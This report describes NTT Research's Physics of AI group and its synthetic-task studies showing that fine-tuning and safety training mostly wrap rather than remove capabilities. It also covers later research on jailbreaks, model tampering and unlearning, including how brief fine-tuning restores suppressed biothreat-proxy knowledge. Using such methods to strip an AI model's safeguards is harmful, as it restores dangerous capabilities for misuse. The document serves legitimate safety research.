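# How alignment researchers have received the work of NTT Research's Physics of AI Group

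## The group, its method and its partners in alignment research

The Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group is a team at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Hidenori Tanaka, a physicist by training, leads it. He and his colleagues train small neural networks on artificial tasks whose rules they wrote themselves, and watch how the networks change as they learn. They hope this will help explain learning in much larger models, including the language models behind commercial chatbots.

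Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, often cite one study that Tanaka co-wrote with academics at the University of Cambridge, University College London (UCL) and the University of Michigan. The study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), examines fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a model after its main training, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests. In the small models studied, fine-tuning mostly hid abilities without removing them. If large models work the same way, anyone able to train a model a little further could undo a good deal of its safety training.

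### From a photonics lab to a group of its own

NTT Research opened in July 2019. Its Physics and Informatics (PHI) Lab works largely on computing with light. According to NTT Research (2025), the lab turned to machine learning because it wanted to build computing systems that use far less power and saw that it would need to understand the "black box" of neural networks to do so. Tanaka joined in 2020, after a doctorate at Harvard and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, and led the lab's Intelligent Systems Group.

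The team was soon based mostly at Harvard. In January 2022 NTT Research announced a joint project with Harvard scientists on how animals' nervous systems respond, which it hoped would inform future AI. Tanaka says his group physically moved to the university's Center for Brain Science that March. In April 2024 the company's foundation endowed a fellowship programme there in what it calls the "physics of intelligence". According to NTT Research (2024), the gift lasts two years, can be renewed for up to three more, and would total over $1.7 million if renewed. It can pay for two postdoctoral researchers, and Harvard controls the fund.

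NTT Research made the team a separate group on 10 April 2025, about five years after the work began. The company named Tanaka, the research scientist Maya Okawa and the postdoctoral fellow Ekdeep Singh Lubana as the group's three core members. One of the aims it listed for the group was building ethics into models "from within, rather than through a patchwork of fine-tuning", which is close to the practical conclusion of the 2024 study.

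The team's name has since changed from "group" to "lab". Its current web page, NTT Research's *PAI Lab*, has the heading "Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories"; an older version, NTT Research's *PAI Group*, has nearly the same text but uses "group" instead of "lab". The company seems to have changed the name around the middle of 2026 without announcing it. NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026), a release of 6 July, uses "group" nearly throughout but "lab" in the closing boilerplate.

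That release is also the best, though imperfect, guide to the team's membership in 2026. Tanaka, Okawa, Lubana and Eric Bigelow, of Harvard's psychology department, all list the group as an affiliation on papers accepted that summer. But on another paper Lubana lists only Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and Bigelow lists both the group and Goodfire. Affiliations often reflect where people worked when they did the research. Mai Uchida, a Harvard researcher with a background in paediatric psychiatry, joined in October 2025, according to the news page NTT Research's *PAI*.

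### Tasks with known answers

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset. Jain and colleagues use the term narrowly, for further training at a learning rate that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the average rate in pretraining. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Their conclusions therefore apply to fine-tuning at low learning rates, not to more aggressive retraining.

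To tell whether fine-tuning has removed an ability from a commercial model, a researcher needs to know that the model had the ability beforehand, what in the training data produced it, and what the network computes internally when it uses the ability correctly. Outsiders have almost none of this information. Jain and colleagues give much the same reason for working with artificial data, saying that it is unclear what a language model can do and what data it has seen.

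A synthetic task avoids the difficulty because the researchers write the rules that generate the training data, so they know which regularities they put in it and the right answer for every input. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) took a standard collection of small photographs sorted into ten classes and added to each a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the class. A network could then score well by recognising the object or by finding the box. To learn which it did, the researchers made copies of the data in which they removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it and randomised the photograph. If the network's accuracy collapses when only the box has moved, the network was relying on the box.

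That inference is much harder to draw from ordinary photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, and pasting a cow onto a beach also changes the lighting and the edges. The photographs in this experiment were natural, and only the box was artificial. The main experiments in the fine-tuning study are entirely artificial. The networks read strings of letters and count how often a given letter occurs.

Controlling the data also lets the researchers control a network's training history. Small networks take little compute to train, so the researchers can train a second one from scratch that differs in a single respect, such as never having been trained on the ability in question, and use it as a baseline. They need this baseline when an ability seems to "return" after fine-tuning. A network that relearns something quickly may have kept it all along, or the thing may simply be easy to learn, and researchers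 can tell which only by comparing the two networks. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large commercial model with one part of the data left out.

Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) to test what information they contain. For example, a network might first learn to count the letter a in a string and then be fine-tuned to count the letter b instead. A researcher can still train a probe on one of the middle layers to predict the number of a's, and she can score it exactly because she knows the true number for every string. If the probe does about as well as it did before fine-tuning, information about the old count has survived. A probe alone cannot show whether the network still uses that information. Jain and colleagues accepted that every tool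 of this kind has known pitfalls, and ran several of them on each experiment.

Some of Tanaka's earlier papers used physics fairly literally, applying symmetry and conservation laws to the mathematics of training. The later work mostly borrows the experimental style of physics. The company describes creating "systematically controllable spaces of AI" and observing, step by step, how the models in them learn and predict. Okawa, Lubana, Tanaka and others have used such set-ups to study how image generators combine concepts and how language models reason in steps, so the fine-tuning study is part of a larger programme.

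The programme's stated aim is also modest. Jain and colleagues wrote that the goal of such papers is "not necessarily to provide accurate explanations for the success of LLMs" (large language models) but to develop concrete hypotheses from which researchers can build experiments and tools. On that reading, a result from letter-counting gives researchers a reason to run a test on a large model, and they would need to run that test before citing the result as a fact about large models.

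### Cambridge and London

Tanaka has his own ties to the alignment field. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, describes him in its profile *Hidenori Tanaka* as the leader of a "Science of AI for Alignment" group within the Harvard programme. The joint papers, though, are connected to the field largely through David Krueger, who was at Cambridge when he worked on them.

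Krueger's papers with Lubana reflect his interests. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh* lists *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a 42-author survey of open problems with Krueger as last author. It also lists papers Krueger and Lubana co-wrote on evaluating attempts to steer a model's behaviour and on using probes to detect high-stakes conversations.

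The London partners came from the UCL DARK Lab, a reinforcement learning group where Tim Rocktäschel is a professor and Edward Grefenstette an honorary professor. The lab studies agents that learn by trial and error, especially in open-ended environments that keep producing new situations and offer no reliable reward signal. That is rather different from fine-tuning small language models on letter-counting. The obvious link is Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at UCL whose thesis, according to MATS, dealt with generalisation in language-model fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning agents.

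Tanaka and Krueger co-wrote only two papers in the bibliography. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* appeared at a workshop in 2022 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. It is relevant to alignment for its finding that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on a misleading cue. The fine-tuning study, which the UCL group joined, appeared at a workshop in 2023 and at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2024. The bibliography lists 49 publications and runs to 2025, but it has no later paper by all three groups. Neither Krueger nor the two UCL professors co-wrote any of the ICML papers that NTT announced in July 2026.

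Lubana and Krueger kept publishing together without Tanaka. With Abhinav Menon and Manish Shrivastava, they used formal languages, another kind of synthetic data, to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activations into interpretable parts. Their paper on high-stakes conversations, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), is joint work with the group only in a loose sense. NTT Research counted it among its own contributions in *NTT Scientists Contribute Fifteen Research Papers to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), and listed the NTT–Harvard programme alongside Cambridge, University College, Goodfire and others. But Tanaka is not an author, and Lubana appears to be the paper's only connection to NTT.

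### Who did what

The fine-tuning study includes a statement of contributions. Lubana conceived the project's direction and developed the hypotheses about the limits of fine-tuning, with input from Kirk. Samyak Jain, then at Cambridge, led the experiments. Jain and Lubana drafted the artificial tasks and came up with two of the main analyses, pruning and reverse fine-tuning. Pruning deletes selected parts of a network to see what behaviour comes back. Reverse fine-tuning trains a fine-tuned model again on its original task to see how fast the old behaviour returns. Kirk proposed and ran the tests on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories that is the closest the paper gets to real language, with input from Lubana, Jain, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel. Lubana led the writing of the main text. Krueger was "the primary senior advisor", and Tanaka was one of four others who advised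 and also helped to design the figures.

Calling it "NTT's fine-tuning paper" is misleading, because Tanaka was the only one of the eight authors to give NTT as an affiliation. Lubana gave Michigan and Harvard. The funders named in the acknowledgements are BERI (the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative), the US National Science Foundation and a doctoral training centre at UCL. The company has hardly claimed the paper as its own either. When it launched the group in 2025, it highlighted three past achievements: a method for pruning networks, an algorithm for removing bias from language models, and insights into how AI learns concepts.

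NTT described Lubana in April 2024 as a PHI Lab intern, and he had been publishing with Tanaka since 2021, so the two men were in the habit of using purpose-built data to answer questions about training well before this project. Both listed NTT as an affiliation on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, and a footnote marks equal advising, presumably between Krueger and Tanaka, whose names come last. It seems fair to credit the NTT team with a large part of the approach and a smaller part of this particular result. Both papers came out before the group formally existed, the earlier by almost two years, counting from its conference publication, and the later by about one.

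The sequel, which deals directly with safety training, is even harder to attribute to the group. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used synthetic data to study how models learn to refuse unsafe requests and why some disguised requests get through. They ran parallel experiments on Meta's Llama models where they could. Jain did the work during an internship at the company Five AI, and most of his co-authors were at Five AI or Oxford. Nobody on the paper lists NTT as an affiliation, and neither Krueger nor anyone from UCL is an author. The paper's connection to Tanaka's group is Lubana, who listed Harvard's Center for Brain Science alongside Michigan.

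Lubana finished his doctorate at Michigan in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, he then worked at the Harvard centre with Tanaka and Krueger as co-advisers, which makes him the only person who formally belonged to both sides of the collaboration. His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Ekdeep Singh*, now lists his affiliation as Goodfire. He has kept some ties to his former collaborators. One of the ICML 2026 papers, on how language models update their beliefs, has authors from Goodfire, Harvard, Stanford and NTT, including Tanaka and Bigelow.

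Kirk later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he worked on safeguards against misuse, particularly in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. He is now acting lead of its alignment red-teaming team, which stress-tests whether models behave as intended. ML Anthology lists him as third author, after Zora Che and Stephen Casper, of *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). A second entry, under "Robert Kirk", includes *Deep Ignorance* (2025), on filtering pretraining data to improve tamper resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive when someone trains its weights further. Kirk had earlier studied a small version of this problem in the TinyStories models, when he trained them not to write plot twists and then checked how quickly the twists came back.

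## The case for synthetic tasks: the joint studies of fine-tuning

A chatbot that starts refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to fulfil them, or may have kept the ability and learned something small that blocks it. The two cases look the same from outside. Jain and colleagues listed three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability: delete it, change how it shows in the output, or make the model rely more on some other ability. Researchers can tell these apart with a synthetic task because they know what to look for inside the network.

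The authors wanted hypotheses and tools that others could apply to language models, so it seems fair to judge the work by whether it produced any. It produced the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly makes a small change on top of abilities that survive. It also produced reverse fine-tuning, a test that anyone who can train a model's weights can run on a model of any size.

### A cue that fine-tuning left in place

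An earlier experiment on images had suggested the same thing. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its loss, a measure of its error, is low. Researchers had already found that they could often move one network's weights gradually along a simple path to those of another network trained on the same data, with the loss staying low throughout. Lubana and colleagues asked whether this holds when the two networks solve the task differently. They trained one classifier on photographs with the small box that revealed the class, and another on photographs without it. The first came to rely on the box and the second on the object in the picture.

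Curved low-loss paths connected the two networks. Performance broke down along the straight path, where each point is a weighted average of the two sets of weights, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to align the networks. They conjectured that a breakdown on the straight path always means the two networks rely on different features of the input. They showed this for a simplified model with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments in other cases.

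Fine-tuning at a low learning rate usually leaves a network on a straight low-loss path from where it started, which suggested that it might also leave the network's reliance on the box unchanged. The conjecture does not strictly imply this, because it covers only paths with a barrier. In one test, 60% of the pretraining images carried the box, and the researchers then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without it. Afterwards the network classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 23.6% when they moved the box at random. When they kept the box and swapped in a random photograph, the network still gave the answer that matched the box 83.4% of the time.

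Higher learning rates could end the network's reliance on the box, but the authors expected them to also destroy much of what it had learned in pretraining, so that fine-tuning would need about as much data as training from scratch. Low rates also worked in one case, when the box had predicted the class perfectly in pretraining. That network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to change to do the new task at all.

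The paper also introduces a fine-tuning method that pushes the weights across a barrier. In the test above, the network fine-tuned this way followed the box only 8.75% of the time, roughly chance for ten classes, and lost less than two points of accuracy on images without the box. The method did less well on a dataset with a hundred classes. When 90% of that dataset's pretraining images had carried a cue, the network still followed it 46% of the time after fine-tuning.

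### Capabilities and wrappers

In the fine-tuning study, Jain and colleagues needed a definition of "capability" under which a network can have one without showing it. They split each input into a marker that tells the network which task to do and the data to do it on. They defined a capability as a function *f* from data to answers, such as counting the a's in a string of letters. A network possesses the capability if, for every input with that task's marker, a linear readout (the simplest kind of probe) from one of its layers gives the right answer, *f*(*x*), for the data *x*. They called this definition idealised and did not expect every ability of a real language model to fit it.

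The definition sets a low bar, because the answer only has to be readable somewhere inside the network, even if the network can't act on it. So the main claim, that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", is partly a claim about what information survives. Readers who think of a capability as something a model can do will want evidence that the behaviour comes back, which the pruning and reverse fine-tuning experiments were used to provide.

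Fine-tuning can reuse an old capability *f* by putting a second function *g*, which the researchers called a wrapper, on top of it, so that the network outputs *g*(*f*(*x*)). The old capability is strongly relevant to the new task if *g*(*f*(*x*)) is correct on every input the task covers. It is weakly relevant if *g*(*f*(*x*)) is correct on the fine-tuning examples only because they share some quirk, and fails on other inputs. In the weakly relevant case, the researchers often found particular neurons or layers in the later half of the network that seemed to carry out *g*.

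### Counting a's and b's

The main experiments used networks of about three million parameters that read strings of a's, b's and c's generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities attached. Suppose a network learns to count a's in pretraining, and the researchers then fine-tune it to count b's using only strings with exactly one more b than a. The network can get every answer right either by learning to count b's or by continuing to count a's and adding one.

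A string that breaks the pattern shows whether the network has learned to count b's or only to count a's and add one. Given four a's and two b's, the right answer is two, but a network that counts a's and adds one answers five. Here *f* is counting a's and *g* is adding one. The old capability is only weakly relevant because *g*(*f*(*x*)) is wrong whenever the pattern doesn't hold.

Jain and colleagues varied relevance by changing how often the networks had to count b's in pretraining. They fine-tuned at two main learning rates, by their account a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned the shortcut. In one condition, b was the letter to count in one pretraining example in a thousand, and every fine-tuning string contained the pattern. After fine-tuning at the higher rate, the network scored 100% on new strings with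 the pattern and 0% on strings without it. It also seemed to have forgotten how to count a's, as its accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 17.5% on strings without the pattern.

A network pretrained with b as the target in 30% of examples could already count b's, and it mostly continued to do so after fine-tuning. When the pattern appeared in 80% of the fine-tuning strings, the network counted b's perfectly in test strings with or without the pattern. When the pattern appeared in all the fine-tuning strings, even this network counted correctly in only 19.6% of test strings without it.

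To test whether a-counting had survived in the networks that took the shortcut, the researchers deleted neurons by setting them to zero. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored a-counting and made b-counting correspondingly worse. They chose the neurons that they estimated raised the error on a-counting the most, so the search used the old task's answers. That makes the result a little less striking, but zeroing so few neurons is unlikely to create a counter from nothing.

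They repeated the test on a counting network built with Tracr, a software tool that compiles a short program directly into a network's weights. Because this network was compiled instead of trained, they knew its original computation exactly. After they fine-tuned it on strings with the pattern, deleting a single weight could raise its accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

The probing results mostly agreed, since in most conditions a probe could read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network about as well as from the original. Probe accuracy dropped only when the higher learning rate was combined with a weakly relevant capability. In that case, fine-tuning had probably destroyed some of the information or at least made it harder to read.

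The compiled networks show a clearer limit. After fine-tuning the counter at the highest learning rate they tried, the authors could not revive its original computation. Another compiled network sorted letters to find the fifth largest. Fine-tuning damaged its sorting step at learning rates that had left the counter's computation intact, and only the lowest rate preserved the sorting step. The authors wrote that their findings were consistent across all settings, which seems overstated given the sorting network. Their claim that fine-tuning "rarely" alters underlying capabilities holds for low learning rates, and how low appears to depend on the computation.

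### What fast relearning proves

Reverse fine-tuning is a stricter test than a probe, because the network has to perform the old task again. For comparison, Jain and colleagues took a network that had learned in pretraining to count b's and trained it to count a's. The network reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after about 4,500 steps.

Networks that had once counted a's relearned the skill in 100 to 1,000 steps if it was strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task, and in about 3,000 if it was weakly relevant. They could relearn it even at the lower learning rate.

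The result for strongly relevant capabilities is convincing. But the wrapper hypothesis is mainly about weakly relevant capabilities, and for these, relearning took 3,000 steps against 4,500 for learning from scratch, a saving of only a third. A network that had lost half its mechanism for counting a's would probably also relearn faster than one that never had any. Fast relearning is good evidence that something useful remained, but it cannot establish that nothing was lost. For weakly relevant capabilities, the pruning result is stronger evidence.

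Jain and colleagues also tried to destroy the ability to count a's on purpose, by training networks to give the number of b's whenever the input called for the number of a's, which made the old answer wrong. Reverse fine-tuning restored a-counting about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and more quickly than the comparison network or a network trained from scratch could learn it.

In another test, networks learned several instructions for the same count. Fine-tuning with one instruction suppressed a-counting for that instruction, but the networks still counted perfectly with the others, provided b-counting had been common enough in pretraining.

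### Plot twists

The TinyStories test used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The researchers pretrained models of 91 million parameters, small even for 2023, to write stories with the requested features. They then tried three ways of fine-tuning the models to stop writing twists. The first was to filter out every story with a twist. The second was to filter and also add a request for a twist to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request. The third was to filter and replace the label "foreshadowing" with "twist".

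Finally they reverse fine-tuned all the models on stories with twists. They gave the same training to a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. A version of GPT-3.5, which they had fine-tuned to recognise twists and which was right 92% of the time, judged the output. Jain and colleagues reported these shares of stories with a twist:

| Method | Learning rate | Before reverse fine-tuning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
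|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, false requests | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering, relabelling | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering, false requests | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering, relabelling | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

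After 30 steps, 44 to 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

The table is weaker evidence than it seems. Every figure except the 82% is a rounded multiple of one sixteenth. The authors do not state how many stories they scored for each entry, but sixteen looks likely. If so, the control's 31% is five stories, and a 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 14% to 56%. Four of the six fine-tuned models reached thirteen or fourteen stories at 30 steps, which is hard to attribute to chance. Chance could explain the results of the two models trained on false requests, which reached nine and seven.

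Those four models also started with higher scores. Between 31% and 69% of their stories had twists before any reverse fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not suppressed the behaviour very well. (The authors wrote that most of the methods pushed these scores, which they called noisy, close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with the table.) The models trained on false requests make the fairest comparison, since they started at 12% like the control. Both scored higher than the control at 30 and 300 steps, so the direction of the difference fits the hypothesis, but the gap at 30 steps may be only two to four stories.

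The loss curves are better evidence, because they measure error on every word of the stories. The fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, and settled at a level the control never reached. Probes showed that fine-tuning had removed only a little information about twists, and somewhat more at the higher learning rate. The probes tested whether the model's activations registered a twist in a finished story, which is easier than writing a twist.

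### From counting to refusing

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain and colleagues built a synthetic version of refusal, which none of the earlier models had learned. They observed that a request is usually unsafe because of the combination of task and concept. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Each synthetic input therefore paired tasks, which were rules for replacing one symbol with another, with a string from a grammar that stood for the concept. The pairing determined whether the input counted as unsafe. The network had to carry out the tasks on safe inputs and output a fixed "null" symbol, representing a refusal, on unsafe ones.

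The study compared three training methods. Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model on the preferred response alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred response over a worse one, relative to the model it started from. The version of unlearning tested rewards the preferred response and directly penalises the worse one. On ordinary inputs, networks trained by any of the three methods handled at least 98.6% of the safe ones correctly and refused at least 99.6% of the unsafe ones.

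They use linear algebra to explain how the networks refuse. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. There may be directions in the output that *W* cannot reach from any input, and these make up the left null space of *W*. Safety fine-tuning adds a change, Δ*W*, to the weights. They found that in the last layers of the network, the output of Δ*W* lay mostly in this null space. This was much less true of a network that they had fine-tuned only to follow instructions. They also found that Δ*W* responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

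An unsafe input therefore picks up an extra component that the original layer could not have produced, and the rest of the network can use it to refuse. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs fell into separate clusters, which were further apart under DPO and unlearning than under supervised fine-tuning. To check cause and effect, the authors scaled Δ*W* up and down. Scaling it beyond its full size made the supervised model harder to jailbreak and only slightly reduced its performance on safe inputs, but models trained with the other two methods did not benefit.

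This is close to the wrapper idea, and the best evidence for it comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The paper tests three synthetic kinds. Two of them got the network to carry out the forbidden task at least 92% of the time under every training method, and the third did so between 27% and 93% of the time. The successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so Δ*W* had little effect on them. Since the network performs the task correctly when Δ*W* has little effect, it must still have the ability to perform it.

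The researchers then checked parts of the account on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, small open-weight models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. They wrote about 50 short safe and unsafe prompts, used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 of each kind, and set aside 100 for evaluation. In both chat models, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, as in the synthetic networks. For Llama-2 only, they also compared the weights of the base and chat versions. The weights had changed largely in the left null space of the original weights, and activations for unsafe prompts had moved more than those for safe ones. They plotted these results but gave no figures for the size of the effects.

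The weight comparison has a further weakness, which the authors acknowledged. In the synthetic experiments, they compared against a network fine-tuned only on instructions. Meta had not released an equivalent version of Llama-2, so the difference between its base and chat models combines the effects of instruction training and safety training. The authors used only the synthetic networks to test their explanation of why jailbreaks succeed.

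## How alignment and interpretability researchers have used the work

Alignment researchers have cited the joint studies to justify new training methods, and have reused the idea behind reverse fine-tuning to test whether a model has really lost a capability. One large project nearly repeats, on real text, the comparison between a suppressed capability and one the model never learned. Most of this work uses language models with seven or eight billion parameters, about eighty times as many as the TinyStories models.

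### A reason to train on activations

If fine-tuning leaves an unwanted capability in place, developers can try to remove it with ordinary adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. This may miss a capability that none of those prompts triggers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to reach such capabilities through the model's internal activations.

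Latent adversarial training works on the activations *h* that a prompt produces partway through the network. For each prompt, the researchers have a harmless response *y* and a harmful one *ỹ*. They first look for a small change *δ* that, when added to *h*, makes the model as likely as possible to give *ỹ*. Then they adjust the model's weights so that it gives *y* despite *δ*. They hope this trains away harmful capabilities that are dormant on ordinary prompts.

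Sheshadri and colleagues cite 27 works for the view that fine-tuning changes language models only superficially, and they single out the joint fine-tuning study. They write that Jain and colleagues "likened fine-tuning in LLMs to merely modifying a 'wrapper'" around general-purpose latent capabilities, though the networks in that study mostly counted letters. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* is also among the 27. Sheshadri and colleagues later list it with findings on how little LLMs change during fine-tuning, but its networks classified photographs.

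None of the eleven authors worked on either joint paper. But Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-supervised the project, was a co-author of the 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, as were Lubana and Krueger.

### Relearning as a test

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then ran a test much like reverse fine-tuning, for which they cited Jain and colleagues and seven other works. Retraining on two examples, repeated up to 20 times, raised the models' scores by 15.7 percentage points on average. Models treated with existing unlearning methods regained 74.7% of the performance they had lost. Adding latent adversarial training, their new method, reduced this to 59.9%. They wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that the new method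 removes the underlying circuitry.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader set of tests. Kirk is an author and Lubana is acknowledged for feedback, so this is not an independent use of the group's work. The main text cites the fine-tuning study only once, in a list of 17 works that used brief fine-tuning to bring out suppressed capabilities.

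They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. The best method was circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble the activations that harmful text would normally produce. It cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, with little damage to the model's general abilities. The strongest tampering attack brought accuracy back to 66%.

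None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 percentage points. A model could hardly learn that much biology from 64 examples, so much of the knowledge had probably survived. Only one method resisted fine-tuning well, and it had damaged the model's fluency.

By 2026 researchers could make the case against shallow safeguards without the joint studies. *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), cites neither Jain paper. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, counting only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Such attacks could push every model above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper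 with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Jain and colleagues had warned in their abstract that practitioners could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by training it on a seemingly unrelated task. Hossain and colleagues credit other researchers with the finding.

### A model that never learned

Unlike Jain and colleagues, Sheshadri's and Che's teams lacked a control model that had never learned the material. To make one, they would have had to pretrain a language model again without part of the data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*.

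The paper uses the wrapper finding as its epigraph. Kirk, one of the three joint first authors of the fine-tuning study, was among five people who helped with the paper's technical work, logistics and writing. Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, also co-wrote the other three tampering studies described here, so much of this use of the work comes from one circle of collaborators.

The team pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and removed text related to biological threats for the others. To find this text, they compiled keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject and flagged any document containing at least two keywords. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main pretraining data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used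 at the end. The milder filter treated the main data the same way, but for the final set the researchers used a classifier to review the flagged documents and kept about half of them.

The researchers also used circuit breaking to suppress the unfiltered model's biology knowledge. This gave them models with suppressed knowledge and models that had never acquired it, all with the same architecture and amount of pretraining. Before any tampering, the two kinds did about equally badly on the biology questions.

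O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is what the wrapper hypothesis would predict, though they cite other work on the danger of harmless fine-tuning.

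O'Brien and colleagues made roughly the same comparison as the synthetic studies, at a far larger scale, but did no pruning or probing. Their results support the claim that suppressed knowledge returns much faster than new knowledge is learned, but cannot show that a small, localized change suppressed it. Their control is also less clean. The networks in the letter-counting experiments could differ in a single respect, whereas the filters removed nearly a tenth of the documents and were deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models may therefore have lacked background that would have helped them learn. The team found no loss of ability outside biology, but that does not rule out this possibility.

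The TinyStories control caught up within 3,000 steps, but the filtered models had not caught up after 10,000. One likely reason is that a plot twist is a single kind of event, while the biology questions cover many separate facts. Other teams had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Refusal is also a tendency, so *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence about what a model knows but much weaker evidence about whether refusal training is a wrapper.

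They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Jain and colleagues had similarly little success when they trained networks on wrong answers to destroy their ability to count letters.

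The authors acknowledge that the defence has limits. They note that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 could run more. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text. All the tests measured proxy knowledge, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions and were weaker than others of their size.

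### What happened to "these settings"

In their abstract, Jain and colleagues say that they worked in "synthetic, controlled settings" and then list what they found "in these settings". The epigraph in *Deep Ignorance* starts just after those words, so "Fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" reads like a general law. Kirk co-wrote both papers, so he at least knew of the limit, which may have been left out to keep the epigraph short.

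In the discussion section of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues cite the fine-tuning study for a broader claim, that post-training tools "persistently struggle" to change a model's knowledge deeply enough to prevent its recovery. Jain and colleagues had studied fine-tuning at low learning rates and had not tested methods such as circuit breaking. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* itself support the claim better than the fine-tuning study does.

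*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues, applies the claim about fine-tuning in general to safety training. It credits both Jain papers with having "argued that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive behavioural 'wrapper'". Only the second paper involved training networks to refuse anything, but "argued" is accurate for both. Jain and colleagues had already stretched the finding to safety training in the first paper's abstract, where they warn about losing the safety wrapper.

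The passage also keeps some of the caution by using the word "often". But it does not say that the evidence comes largely from small networks trained on artificial data. It mentions learning rates only when it says that later fine-tuning may bring back suppressed behaviour, especially if developers choose the settings badly.

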